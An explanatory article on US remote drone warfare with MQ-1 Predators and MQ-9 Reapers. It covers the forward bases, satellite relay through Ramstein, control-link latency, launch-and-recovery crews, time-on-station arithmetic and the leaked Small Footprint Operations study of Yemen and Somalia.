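# Remote Drone Warfare and Its Dependence on Forward Bases and Ground Intelligence

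## What remote drone warfare is and what it needs

Remote drone warfare means killing people with armed aircraft that have no one on board and whose pilots may be on another continent. The United States has waged it since October 2001 in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia, Iraq and Libya, mostly with two propeller-driven aircraft, the MQ-1 Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper. Although the pilots are remote, much of the rest of the system, including runways, mechanics and informants, has to be fairly close to the target, and American campaigns have depended on keeping it there.

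### A Reaper mission in August 2025

On 31 August 2025 a Reaper flew over the Middle East for nearly nineteen hours without firing a weapon. The public seldom learns anything about such flights, but this one ended in a crash. Colonel Brian Desautels, who led the U.S. Air Force's investigation, described much of the mission in the *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*.

A crew at a forward base handles take-off and landing, and a separate crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) calls this arrangement remote split operations. On one flight, the pilot and the sensor operator, who works the cameras, were at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, while their wing had its headquarters at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The aircraft was heading back to a "deployed base", and the Air Force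 has not named that base or the country the aircraft was flying over. Contractors can also staff the forward base. One of them, Amentum, supplies launch pilots, sensor operators and mechanics.

The inquiry did not cover the signal's route, but the geographer Derek Gregory described the usual one during the Obama years in *Drone geographies*. The signal travelled through a fibre-optic cable under the Atlantic to Ramstein Air Base in Germany, then to a satellite, then to the aircraft. Senior officers and military lawyers followed operations from Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, while image analysts in the United States reviewed the video. If the August mission had an informant, that person was somewhere near the people the aircraft was filming, and an accident report would not mention them.

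Gregory counted 192 people involved in a single orbit, which is round-the-clock coverage of one area by four aircraft in rotation. Of these, 133 worked outside the combat zone and 59 worked inside it.

The end of the August flight helps show why they were needed. The engine lost its fuel supply, most likely because of a chafed wire. The crew in South Dakota ran through their checklists, tried twice to restart the engine by hand, and glided the aircraft down onto a flat patch of desert, where its landing gear collapsed. Somebody then had to reach the wreck, remove the sensitive equipment and demolish the rest. Changing the engine also required people at the aircraft, and mechanics had fitted this one three days before the flight. It had come from an inspection by its maker, Honeywell, through Air Force bases in Oklahoma and Nevada.

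### From Bosnia to Somalia

The first Predators had neither weapons nor satellite control. During the Balkan wars of the 1990s, the CIA flew an earlier model from a half-derelict airfield in Albania, and the Pentagon flew Predators from one in Hungary (Chris Woods, *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*, 2015). Pilots, sensor operators and analysts worked in huts beside the runway.

The hunt for Osama bin Laden changed this. Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in August 1998, and in September 2000 the CIA began sending unarmed Predators over Afghanistan. On 25 September one sent back live pictures of a tall man in white robes, surrounded by guards, at Tarnak Farms near Kandahar. The CIA watched the man it believed was bin Laden for a total of four hours and 23 minutes over several flights, but it had no way to kill him in time. The plan was to fire cruise missiles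 from a submarine, but he could easily have left while officials gave orders, checked coordinates and consulted lawyers, or while the missile was in flight. His escape gave new urgency to a project to fit the Predator with the Hellfire, a laser-guided anti-tank missile.

Engineers were still testing the combination when al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. According to the Mitchell Institute (2022), armed Predators were in Uzbekistan, on Afghanistan's northern border, three days later. The Air Force crew flying them over Afghanistan sat in a ground control station in the parking lot of CIA headquarters in Virginia, according to the Wilson Center's *Armed Drones Revolutionized Airpower*. Armed drones therefore flew from a nearby base from the start, even though their crew was far away.

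On 7 October, the first night of the war, that crew watched a convoy leave the Kandahar home of Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban. A man who was very probably Omar went into another building. American air commanders in Saudi Arabia had F-16s with 1,000-pound bombs two minutes away and wanted to strike the building. Instead, someone cleared the Predator to fire at a vehicle outside. The generals Woods interviewed were still unsure who gave the clearance. The missile killed several bodyguards, and Omar got away.

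The dispute over who controlled the aircraft continued after that night. The CIA kept its own fleet for secret strikes outside declared war zones, while the Air Force and the special operations forces acquired theirs. In Afghanistan and Iraq, military drones flew over large American armies, but there was no such army in the other countries where the United States used drones. The CIA carried out its first drone strike in Yemen in 2002 and its first in Pakistan in 2004, and American drones began striking in Somalia in 2011.

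The Somali campaign has grown far beyond its early size. American forces carried out 124 airstrikes there in 2025, more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). By 1 December 2026, the military had counted at least 104 more that year, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Drones carried out only some of these strikes. The latest strike hit an area where American-backed Somali government troops were fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab.

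### Find, fix, finish

American officers divide the hunt for a person into three steps, called find, fix and finish. Finding means learning that someone matters and roughly where to look. Fixing means establishing the person's exact location and tracking it until a weapon can arrive. Finishing means striking the person or, in a raid, capturing them. Special operations forces treat the steps as a cycle, because they get the names for the next raid from the phones, papers and prisoners taken in the last one. A missile strike in a country without American troops usually yields none of these.

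In 2000 the CIA had completed the second step, fixing bin Laden's location, as far as anyone could tell, but it had no weapon close enough for the third, finishing the target. Putting the missile on the same aircraft as the camera mostly solved this problem. The Omar episode shows fairly clearly that the advantage wasn't extra firepower, since the F-16s nearby carried far more of it.

The drone is a rather weak bomber, but it can stay over a target for a long time. By mid-November 2001 the CIA's Predators had reportedly fired 40 Hellfire missiles, in a three-month air war of about 6,500 strikes by all aircraft. Even the Reaper cruises at only about 230 miles per hour. *Counterterrorism from the Sky?*, from the think tank CSIS, rates the drone's ability to loiter far above that of any crewed aircraft. This was already the attraction in Bosnia, where a Predator could stay up for almost 24 hours.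 "The bad guys used to just wait for our fighter pilots to leave," Major General Ken Israel, who ran the Pentagon's drone office at the time, told Woods. Later crews often followed one person for weeks or months. They could learn when a man left his house and who travelled with him, and they could hold fire until he was alone.

This surveillance helps most with fixing a target and least with finding one, because someone has to know which house, car or telephone to start from. Analysts sometimes bypass that step by starting from behaviour alone. In a signature strike, they pick out people whose movements match a pattern they associate with militants. CSIS notes that the officials who approve such strikes often know neither the names of the people below nor how many there are.

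### Strength at a distance

The economist Kenneth Boulding gave the best-known account of why force fades with distance. In 1962 he proposed that a country's strength is greatest at home and declines linearly with distance, an idea Pickering (2012) quotes in *Proximity, maps and conflict* as "the further, the weaker". The formula is $S(d) = S_0 - gd$, where $S_0$ is strength at home, $d$ is distance, and $g$, the loss-of-strength gradient, is the amount lost for each unit of distance. If a country has 100 units of strength at home and loses 10 for every thousand miles, it has 30 left at 7,000 miles, where a local rival with 40 is stronger. The rival need not be a state, since Anderton and Carter (2012), in *Geography and Technology of Conflict*, allow its home base to be a rebel group's hideout in the jungle or mountains. The distant country can build up its strength at home, lower $g$ with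 better transport, or set up a forward base, which has less strength than home but is much closer to the fight. The numbers in this example are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Boulding admitted from the start that strength was difficult to measure, and by 1989 he had decided that a usable measure of power was "virtually impossible".

For a crew in South Dakota with missiles over the Middle East, $g$ seems to have fallen to almost nothing. Moving the operator from a hut in Hungary to the American Midwest added thousands of miles but did little to reduce the ability to steer or shoot. Some operators hardly ever see the aircraft they fly. Crews at Whiteman, a base in Missouri, have flown Reapers as far away as the Mediterranean, but no Reaper landed at the base until July 2024, according to Task & Purpose's *Details in an Air Force crash report open window on drone flights*.

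The aircraft itself must still be based fairly close to its target. Afghanistan is some 7,000 miles from the United States. A Reaper at cruising speed would need about thirty hours to fly there, and the Air Force gives its range as 1,150 miles. Ground crews can take it apart, pack it into a single container and send it by cargo plane, but it then needs a runway within range of the target.

Remote warfare also separates the people who decide on a strike from real knowledge of who is under the camera, and miles are a poor measure of that separation. Drone crews like to say that they are eighteen inches from the war, the distance from eye to screen, which is fair for some purposes. But the pictures come without sound. Gregory adds that crews supporting ground troops hear those troops on the radio and exchange messages with them, while everyone else below remains a silent figure, so the closeness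 extends only to the troops. On 12 October 2001, five days after Omar's escape, a CIA drone almost bombed a CIA team in Afghanistan because analysts had apparently mistaken its members for al-Qaeda.

Operating drones from farther away can leave a government knowing less about its targets, because a government that no longer has to send pilots has one less reason to keep anyone nearby. In practice, it tends to send or pay other people instead. *Remote Warfare and the Retooling of American Primacy* (Biegon and Watts, 2022) defines remote warfare as putting physical and political distance between a state and the places where it uses force, and counts special forces, private contractors and local partner armies among its tools, along with drones. By that definition, the conventional army and the voters at home are far from the fighting, but some people still work close to the target.

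### Five dependences

A campaign of this kind needs a link, an airfield, consent, airspace in which a slow aircraft can survive, and intelligence from the ground.

The link carries every command out and every picture back, through satellites and relay stations that may be in a third country. In August 2025 the crew lost the link after their Reaper had lost power and sunk below 2,000 feet. The airfield has to be near enough to leave the aircraft useful time over its target. CSIS points out that because drones can fly for a long time, the United States does not have to win over the countries closest to a threat. This gives it a wider choice of host countries, although it still needs at least one.

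Consent is the open or secret permission of the governments involved, which can include Germany for the relay, Qatar for the command centre, the country that owns the runway, the country where the drone operates and any country it crosses to get there. The Predator and Reaper mostly flew in airspace where nobody could or would shoot them down, although Serbian air defences destroyed at least two Predators in the 1990s. White (2026) reported in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* that roughly 40 Reapers from a fleet of over 200 have crashed since hostilities with Iran increased in 2025, and most of those were shot down. The losses now affect plans to retire and replace the aircraft, according to Stassis (2026) in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans*.

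Ground intelligence is the easiest of the five to overlook, because the drone gathers so much intelligence itself. But a crew also needs human intelligence from informants and allies, and signals intelligence from intercepted calls and phone locations. When American troops left Afghanistan in August 2021, the Biden administration planned to continue surveillance and strikes from outside the country, which it called over-the-horizon operations. CSIS saw a paradox in this plan. With few or no people on the ground, the United States would collect less intelligence, and of lower quality, just as it came to rely on the weapon that needed intelligence most.

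## The control link: crews, satellites and relay stations

When a pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada moves the control stick, the command goes by cable to Ramstein, then by radio to a satellite and down to the drone. The Intercept's *Germany is the Tell-Tale Heart of America's Drone War* (2015) confirmed this route from leaked top-secret slides dated July 2012.

The drone's video returns by the same route and uses far more bandwidth than the commands. According to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, the aircraft sends surveillance video, a second video from its nose for the pilot to steer by, and readings such as wind speed and location. The drone's first sensor ball needed 1 to 3 megabits per second, and its successor needed 3 to 10. An analyst needs about 45 megabits per second to tell whether someone is holding an object the size of an AK-47.

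The military's own satellites could not carry all this data. The older Milstar satellites handled at most 1.5 megabits per second, so the Pentagon rents capacity from commercial operators. One of them, Intelsat, moved its Galaxy-26 satellite from above the United States to above the Indian Ocean in 2009, after the Pentagon found a gap in its coverage. According to The Intercept, the move helped the drone war expand rapidly under President Obama, including to new fronts in Yemen and Somalia.

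Mountains can also block the signal. In places like Afghanistan, crewed jets have circled overhead to relay weak transmissions. The Air Force plans to retire those jets in fiscal 2028 and equip other aircraft to use satellites instead, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

### Why the signal goes through Germany

The drone's local radio uses a part of the spectrum called the C-band, where radio waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth's curve blocks them beyond the horizon. From 20,000 feet the horizon is about 173 miles away, so an antenna on the ground loses contact with a drone at that height once it flies much farther than that. CorpWatch puts the radio's limit at about 170 miles, far too short to reach Yemen from Nevada, which is more than 8,000 miles away.

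A satellite can relay signals past the Earth's curve, but only if both ends have it in view. Most relay satellites are in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator, where they circle once a day and so stay over the same spot. The Earth's curve hides such a satellite from anyone more than about 81 degrees from that spot. Nevada and Yemen are about 164 degrees of longitude apart, slightly too far for one satellite to serve both, so the command needs another link for part of the way. A second satellite could provide it, but the extra trip up and down would add about a quarter of a second in each direction. A cable to Germany adds much less.

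Talmon (2021), in *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*, recounts that three Yemenis who sued Germany over the relay argued that the Earth's curvature made direct control from the United States impossible. They were right about a direct radio link, and about a single-satellite link from Nevada. But a satellite over the Atlantic would be in view from both Virginia and Yemen, though fairly low in the sky. The curvature also doesn't require the relay to be in Germany in particular.

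Ramstein became the relay site partly for historical reasons. In 2000, when the CIA was looking for bin Laden, pilots at Ramstein flew unarmed Predators out of Uzbekistan by satellite. Richard Whittle, who wrote a history of the Predator, told The Intercept that the plan to arm the aircraft ran into a legal problem. A Defense Department lawyer pointed out that nobody could fire a missile from German soil without the German government's permission. The CIA feared that asking would lead to a refusal or a leak. It considered putting the control station on a ship or elsewhere in Europe, but instead moved it to CIA headquarters in Virginia, left the uplink in Germany and connected the two by cable.

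Remote split operations began as a way to avoid asking an ally for permission. They put an ocean between the pilot and the uplink, which the technology turned out to allow.

The arrangement left the United States relying heavily on one site. The Air Force wrote in a 2010 budget request for a new relay station at Ramstein that drone "weapon strikes cannot be supported" without it. A year later it asked for $15 million for a similar backup station at Sigonella in Italy, to avoid a "single point of failure". Builders finished the Ramstein station in late 2013, but the Italian one was still incomplete in November 2014.

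Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator who became a critic of the programme, described much the same dependence as the air force, which had reason to make the need sound absolute because it was asking for money. He said in The Nation's *The Most Important US Air Force Base You've Never Heard Of* that crews had to phone Ramstein before a mission to get a connection to the satellite. In an interview archived by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, he said they also rang whenever the signal weakened.

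### How long a command takes

Radio waves cover 299,792 km in a second. A signal that goes straight up to a geostationary satellite and straight down again therefore takes

$$t = \frac{2 \times 35{,}786}{299{,}792} \approx 0.24 \text{ seconds}$$

The pilot sees the effect of a command only after the picture has made the same trip in reverse, so the two trips together take at least 0.48 seconds, and a little longer in practice because real paths are slanted. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the roughly 9,000 km of cable from Nevada to Ramstein adds about 0.05 seconds each way. That brings the minimum to nearly 0.6 seconds, not counting the time equipment takes to compress, encrypt and decode the signals.

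*Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre) puts the one-way delay in practice at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds, citing a 2005 Dutch report. A command and its returning picture would therefore take between half a second and two seconds. The low end is below the minimum for the Nevada route, so missions flown from there were probably nearer the high end. CorpWatch's figure of about a second from the United States to Yemen and the 2-second delay in SatNews (2009) are both consistent with this. For the first Predator crews, the satellite delay was six seconds, according to a squadron commander quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*.

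For most of a mission the signal delay is tolerable, because a drone circling at 20,000 feet has plenty of room and its autopilot does much of the flying. The delay matters more when the crew fires. If the picture is a second old, a car travelling at 60 km/h is about 17 metres from where it appears on the screen, and the crew has to allow for that.

### Why landing crews had to be nearby

A delay makes landing by hand much harder. A Reaper cruising at 230 miles per hour covers about 200 metres in two seconds. It lands more slowly, but close to the runway it has very little height to spare. If a gust tips a wing, the pilot sees it late, and by the time the correction reaches the aircraft, the wing may have moved again.

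Thirtyacre measured how control delay affects skilled pilots in simulated dogfights. Twenty-nine fighter pilots flew 348 engagements with varying delays, and each received a score from -1 (directly in front of the opponent) to 1 (directly behind, the best position). In the faster fights, a total delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by 0.406, enough to lose against an equal opponent. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted, and with longer delays they often ended up pointing the wrong way. At delays of 0.75 seconds or more, they also had trouble holding their speed because the throttle responded late. Landing is gentler than a dogfight, but it requires the same fine control of bank and speed. Navy engineers studied landings more directly by crashing hundreds of simulated Predators and smaller Pioneer drones to find the delay at which operators lost control (Milliman, in *UAVs test crash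 in simulator during latency testing in latency testing*).

The Air Force responded by putting a second crew beside the runway. McCann's *It takes a team to fly a Predator* describes how one of these launch and recovery elements worked at an undisclosed base in Southwest Asia during the war against Islamic State. A pilot and a sensor operator inspected the aircraft and its maintenance forms, then went to a local control station, ran their checklists and took off using the line-of-sight radio, which has almost no delay. They then handed the drone to the mission control element in the United States, which later flew it back near the base for them to land. Fog could prevent a launch, and crosswinds made it hard to land such a light aircraft smoothly.

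Launching and landing Reapers became a separate career from flying their missions. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who commanded Reaper units, said landing crews "would deploy and just take off and land" (Nieberg, 2026, *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base*). Most Reaper crews had never launched or landed one, according to Munguia in *SLR*. Because of the satellite delay, a second or two at most by then, every forward base still needed pilots, sensor operators and a complete ground cockpit.

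### When the link fails

Before a flight, the crew programs the autopilot with a route to follow if the drone receives no signal for a set time. The route usually leads to a holding point, where the drone circles until the distant crew reconnects or, if the drone is close enough to its base, the landing crew connects to it by local radio.

This does not always work. In September 2009 the Air Force announced that a crew had lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan and that the aircraft was on course to leave the country, so it was evidently not following a route home. An American fighter shot it down over the north before it reached the border.

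The lost-link routine also depends on the rest of the aircraft working. In April 2006 US Customs and Border Protection was flying an unarmed Predator B, the type the Air Force calls the Reaper, along the Mexican border near Nogales, Arizona. When the pilot's console froze, the pilot switched to a second one without first matching its levers to those on the first, and one lever cut off the fuel. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the pilot did not know why the aircraft was losing height and shut off the ground transmitter so that the lost-link routine would take over. The routine called for a climb to 15,000 feet, but the drone could not climb without its engine, and it crashed.

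The Reaper that came down in August 2025 still had its control link after its engine failed. White reports that the pilot guided the aircraft for nearly ten minutes without power.

### Taking off and landing by satellite

Automatic take-off and landing avoids the satellite delay because the autopilot makes the quick corrections on board. The distant crew supervises and can step in if something looks unsafe. The Air Force calls this procedure satellite launch and recovery.

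According to Munguia, satellite takeoff and landing removes the local cockpit, the ground antenna for the line-of-sight radio, and the crew who used them from the forward base. Maintainers start the aircraft with a portable control station, then hand it over to the crew in the United States. Deploying Reapers used to require about 55 maintainers, along with control stations and antennas, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, but exercises in 2022 and 2023 used ten people and a pallet and a half of gear. At a Polish air base in September 2023, eight people did work that had traditionally taken 30 to 150 (Gocso, 2023, *USAFE-AFAFRICA demonstrates breakthrough mobile MQ-9A satellite launch, recovery package*).

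These numbers come from short visits, and they make the new method look somewhat less demanding than it is. In the 2023 exercise, the ten maintainers borrowed towing tractors and other ground equipment from the base they visited, Grand Forks in North Dakota. Eight or ten people can receive a drone, refuel it and send it off again, but a campaign that flies every day also needs people to load missiles and change engines.

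This kind of stopover was first used in combat on 10 December 2022, when a crew in Florida landed a Reaper at an undisclosed air base in Southwest Asia. An HC-130J, a large crewed transport aircraft, had flown in with fuel and refuelling specialists. They refuelled the drone, other airmen prepared it for flight, and the crew in Florida launched it again. Nobody at the base had to fly the Reaper, but the stopover still required a runway, fuel and a ground crew.

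General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, demonstrated the method in 2017, and an Air Force test squadron proved in 2021 that it could work without local control. SatNews' *VMU-3 advancing operations* (2024) reported the first such flight by an all-Marine crew. The method's spread is clearest at Creech, where the 11th Attack Squadron used to teach American and allied crews to land by hand. O'Shea, in *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW*, reports that the squadron flew its last sorties on the C-band radio on 22 May 2025. On 13 October it entered combat for the first time, flying every phase of its missions by satellite. By March 2026 Cantwell was describing satellite take-offs and landings as something any ordinary crew would do. The Air Force intends to give up manual landings entirely, though Munguia gives no date. It probably doesn't expect to need many more landing pilots, since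 it has turned a squadron that trained them into a combat unit.

Removing the forward crew makes the base smaller but leaves the drone more dependent on the satellite and its relay, a drawback that the Air Force's announcements tend to leave out. A drone that lost its satellite link could once fly home to a crew with a separate radio. Without that crew and its antenna, the aircraft has to wait for the satellite connection to return or depend on its own software.

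Using satellites in lower orbits would at least reduce the delay, because the signal would travel a shorter distance. General Atomics has flight-tested a Reaper that uses satellites in low orbit, and its *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* reports a significantly shorter delay in early testing. A signal relayed straight up and down would take less than a hundredth of a second through a satellite 1,000 km up, compared with 0.24 seconds through one in geostationary orbit.

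### Moving the pilots from Africa to North Dakota

Contractors are also moving their pilots home. On 30 October 2026 General Atomics opened a control site near Grand Forks, where its crews will fly Reapers over Africa for the US military's Africa Command. Until now the pilots had worked in Africa. The company leases six of the aircraft to the command under a reconnaissance contract that runs from 2022 to 2029, according to D'Urso (2026), in *GA-ASI Opens Remote Split Operation Facility to Remotely Fly MQ-9s for AFRICOM*.

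John Hoeven, the North Dakota senator who helped bring the site to the state, said the move would save more than $10 million a year. The company's chief executive, Linden Blue, expected about 50 local jobs and greater safety for staff (Felstead (2026), in *GA-ASI inaugurates new RSO facility in North Dakota*). Both men have an interest in the project, but the savings are plausible because housing and protecting a pilot in Africa costs more than employing one in Grand Forks. Blue said the company would need fewer people overseas, but the Reapers still need runways and mechanics there.

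## The airfield: how distance reduces time over the target

A runway is more useful the closer it is to the target. A Reaper burns fuel flying there and back, so a longer trip leaves it less time to watch the target.

### Calculating time on station

Suppose a drone can stay in the air for $E$ hours, flies at speed $v$, and has to watch a place at distance $d$ from its runway. The trip out takes $d/v$ hours and the trip home takes as long again. The remainder is its time on station:

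$$T = E - \frac{2d}{v}$$

Time over the target falls in a straight line with distance, as strength does in Boulding's model. Endurance takes the place of strength at home, and each kilometre from the airfield to the target subtracts $2/v$ hours. A faster drone therefore loses less time per kilometre, while one with more endurance starts with more hours.

Watching a place around the clock takes several aircraft. Air Force Reserve Command describes airmen working in shifts until one aircraft lands and another takes its place. Between flights, ground crews need some time $M$ to inspect, repair, refuel and rearm each drone. A full cycle of flying and servicing therefore lasts $E + M$ hours and yields $T$ hours of coverage. The number of aircraft needed for one continuous orbit is the ratio of the two:

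$$N = \frac{E + M}{E - 2d/v}$$

The table shows the calculation for an illustrative drone that can fly for 20 hours at 300 km/h and needs 10 hours on the ground between flights.

| Distance to target | Hours in transit | Time on station | Aircraft for one orbit | Flying hours per hour of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 3.3 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 km | 6.7 | 13.3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 km | 13.3 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
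| 3,000 km | 20 | 0 | No coverage | No coverage |

Time on station falls steadily with distance, but the number of aircraft needed to keep one over the target rises faster and faster. Moving the base from 500 to 1,000 km away adds less than half an aircraft to the fleet, while moving it from 1,000 to 2,000 km doubles the fleet. At 3,000 km no number of aircraft is enough, because each has to turn back as it arrives.

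A single orbit at 500 km needs two aircraft, since 1.8 must be rounded up, but a base that runs five such orbits could share nine aircraft among them. These figures are minimums because the formula ignores breakdowns, headwinds and reserve fuel. The US military usually assigns four aircraft to an orbit, which leaves a comfortable margin at 500 km but would not be enough at 2,000 km.

Distance also takes up more of pilots' time. At 2,000 km, each hour of coverage takes three hours of flying, and someone has to supervise the aircraft for all three, even if they are doing it from Nevada.

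### From the Gulf to Afghanistan

When American troops left Afghanistan in August 2021, their drones had to fly there from the Persian Gulf. Iran lies directly in the way, so the aircraft go south around Iranian airspace, out over the Arabian Sea, and then north across western Pakistan, according to 19FortyFive. The trip from the United Arab Emirates to Kabul measures a little over 2,000 km on a map, which takes a Reaper about five and a half hours at its cruising speed of 230 miles (370 km) per hour.

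Published estimates of travel time vary considerably. The most pessimistic came from the nominee to command American forces in the Middle East, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Lieutenant General Michael E. Kurilla* (2022). Kurilla described an extended-range MQ-9 Reaper that could fly for 30 hours but needed ten to reach the target and ten to return, so travel took up about two-thirds of its flying time. He told the senators that keeping one over the target would take "two and a half MQ-9s", with one taking off every ten hours.

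That total is too low even on his own figures. If a drone takes off every ten hours and each stays up for 30, three are always in the air: one flying out, one over the target and one flying home. Allowing ten hours on the ground between flights raises the requirement to four.

Venable (2021), in *U.S. Over-the-Horizon Capability for Afghanistan*, was more optimistic about the flight. He estimated that drones would take four hours to fly from the Emirates to central Afghanistan and five to the north, with another hour for those based in Qatar. He expected a Reaper to have more than eight hours over any part of the country. Pettyjohn (2021), in *Over-the-Horizon Does Not Have to Mean Next Door*, estimated more than ten hours.

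Some of the disagreement probably comes from how much the drone is carrying. An Air Force general said the Reaper could fly for 32 hours with nothing hanging from its wings, according to Host's *Top US Air Force officer sees MQ-9 Reaper UAV as prime candidate*. With a full load of bombs and missiles, a Reaper flew a combat mission of just over 16 hours in June 2017, U.S. Air Forces Central reported. Taking two four-hour trips out of 16 hours leaves Venable's eight. The extended-range version makes up some of the difference by carrying another 1,350 pounds of fuel in two external tanks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Long-Range Reaper Goes to War*.

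Kurilla's ten-hour trip is harder to explain. It implies a speed of only about 200 km/h from the Emirates, or somewhat more from Qatar. A crew trying to stretch the fuel to 30 hours may well fly slowly, and he may have chosen round numbers. Still, his estimate and Venable's imply similar numbers of aircraft. On Venable's timings, a drone that spends eight hours over the target spends at least half its flight in transit, and up to 60% if it flies from Qatar to the north. With a ten-hour turn-round, one orbit would need 3.25 to 3.75 aircraft on Venable's timings and four on Kurilla's.

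These journeys also show that the Reaper can fly farther in total than its published range of 1,150 miles, since a return trip to Kabul is more than twice that distance. On 27 August 2021, an extended-range Reaper flew from a Gulf base to Nangarhar, in the far east of Afghanistan, and struck a man the US military described as an Islamic State planner (Informa Markets, 2021).

The distance didn't prevent a strike, but it made a late start a serious problem. If no Reaper is already overhead, the next one arrives four to six hours after someone requests it. Venable estimated that a Tomahawk cruise missile from the Gulf would need only an hour to an hour and a half, and even that kind of delay was too long in the hunt for bin Laden. The drone has an advantage over the missile only if it is already overhead when needed, which is why the number of orbits matters so much.

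One orbit was also far less coverage than commanders were used to. Before the withdrawal, Kurilla sometimes had as many as 12 sensors on a single target, to follow people as they separated and to watch for approaching civilians. By his figures, keeping 12 Reapers over a target from the Gulf would require 36 in the air at once.

### A leaked study of Yemen and Somalia

The most detailed public evidence from an actual campaign comes from a secret Pentagon study that The Intercept obtained and published in October 2015. The Pentagon's task force on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance produced the full version, *Small Footprint Operations 2/13*, in February 2013 and a shorter summary, *Small Footprint Operations 5/13*, that May. The charts list IBM as the source of the analysis.

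The team studied Task Force 48-4, a special operations unit that hunted members of al-Qaeda and al-Shabaab in Yemen and Somalia. Between July and October 2012, the team interviewed the unit's staff and collected data on operations from January 2011 to June 2012. The data came from surveillance logs, situation reports, aircraft coverage records and the short target summaries that officers called baseball cards. The team compared the results with earlier studies of Iraq in 2007 and Afghanistan in 2008.

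The Intercept's *Firing Blind* points out that the military was then eager to argue for more bases, more drones and better eavesdropping equipment, which is a good reason to be careful with the study's recommendations and its estimates of how many aircraft the unit needed. The flight records are probably more reliable.

In Iraq, 80% of the raids and strikes took place within 150 km of an airfield. Places of interest in Yemen were on average 471 km from the main base in Djibouti, and those in Somalia were 1,065 km away. Aircraft spent about half their flight time in transit and produced 38% fewer orbits per flight than in other theatres. Their transit time totalled 36,392 hours, which the team equated with losing almost three orbits a day.

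The unit needed an average of 15 flights a day to sustain 2.9 orbits over Yemen, or about four and a half hours of coverage per flight. Over Somalia, four flights a day sustained 0.9 of an orbit. Special Operations Command had approved a requirement of six orbits for Yemen and three for Somalia, so both countries had less than half the required coverage.

The shortage produced gaps that the team called "blinking". On an ordinary day, the unit kept two orbits on its main target and 0.85 on a second. On the day of a strike or capture, it moved aircraft to the main target, raising coverage there to 2.5 orbits and reducing coverage of the second target to 0.4. Crews could lose sight of the second target and have to start the search again.

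The full study calls these gaps a key factor in failures to find and fix people, but the summary connects them with only about 10% of those failures. Trouble identifying the person was more common. More aircraft would have helped somewhat with identification by giving crews longer to look, but they couldn't supply a missing name or phone number.

A strike could require more hours of surveillance than one Predator could provide in a single flight. On 21 January 2012 the unit killed a man in Somalia whom it called Objective Peckham, after a failed attempt the previous June and a sighting nine days earlier that did not lead to a strike. At 03:59 that day, a white SUV entered a compound the unit was watching. Just after five, the crew noticed an adult with heavy strides and a slight limp. They began following a vehicle at 08:11, analysts matched an electronic signal at 10:39, and aircraft were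 still watching the scene at 12:54. The surveillance lasted almost nine hours, but a Predator from Djibouti could spend only about six over that part of Somalia.

### Why so much time went on travel

The illustrative drone spends 17% of its flight time in transit at 500 km and 33% at 1,000 km, well below the half that the Pentagon team found. The figures differ mostly because the aircraft differ. The team listed what each type could do from its bases in the region, with speeds that appear to be in knots.

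| Aircraft | Cruising speed | Endurance | Hours over Sanaa, Yemen | Hours over Mogadishu, Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-28 (crewed) | 270 | 6 | 3 | Not given |
| Predator | 70–90 | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Reaper | 175 | 14 | 10 | 9 |

The drone in the example has the Predator's endurance and nearly the Reaper's speed, but no aircraft on this list had both. A Predator could stay up for 20 hours but flew at about 150 km/h, so it spent 14 of those hours flying to Mogadishu and back. The Reaper was twice as fast but could stay up for only 14 hours, less than half as long as Kurilla later expected of the extended-range version.

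The U-28, a small crewed spy plane, was faster still and ran out of fuel after six hours. The unit relied on the U-28 because it had too few drones, and in June 2012 crewed aircraft made most of the flights over Yemen. An orbit required more than four and a half times as many U-28 flights as drone flights, which largely explains the 15 flights a day.

The formula's results are reasonably close to the team's figures. With the Predator's endurance, a speed of 80 knots and the average distance to targets in Somalia, it gives 5.6 hours on station, compared with the team's six for Mogadishu. For the Reaper, it gives 7.4 hours, compared with nine. The team's Reaper figure may be higher because it reflects flights from Ethiopia, where contractors also operated drones.

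Indirect routes probably reduced time over the target even further, since the formula assumes that aircraft fly straight there. The team reported that political problems made it harder to plan flights over other countries, but it didn't estimate how many hours the detours added.

### Killing instead of capturing

Distance also reduced what the unit learned from each operation. In Iraq and Afghanistan, prisoners and captured material had supplied most of the phone numbers, locations and names for later raids, often within days. In Yemen and Somalia, 75% of the operations that reached a person ended in a killing, so the unit gained far less information for later ones.

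The team thought this lack of captured material was the main reason for the campaign's slow pace. Of 14 people on the approved target list in January 2012, 11 were still on it at the end of the study period. The unit completed only three operations in East Africa in 18 months, whereas forces in Iraq had once averaged about eight a day. That comparison overstates the effect of missing intelligence, because the rules were also much stricter outside declared war zones and the list of permitted targets was far shorter.

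The unit turned to intercepted communications to replace the intelligence that raids would have supplied. Signals intelligence provided two-thirds of the leads through which it found targets and more than half of the sources in the baseball cards. Much of this intelligence came from foreign governments. Reports from human sources, mainly the CIA's, made up most of the rest. The team judged this material less timely and less focused than what soldiers gather in raids.

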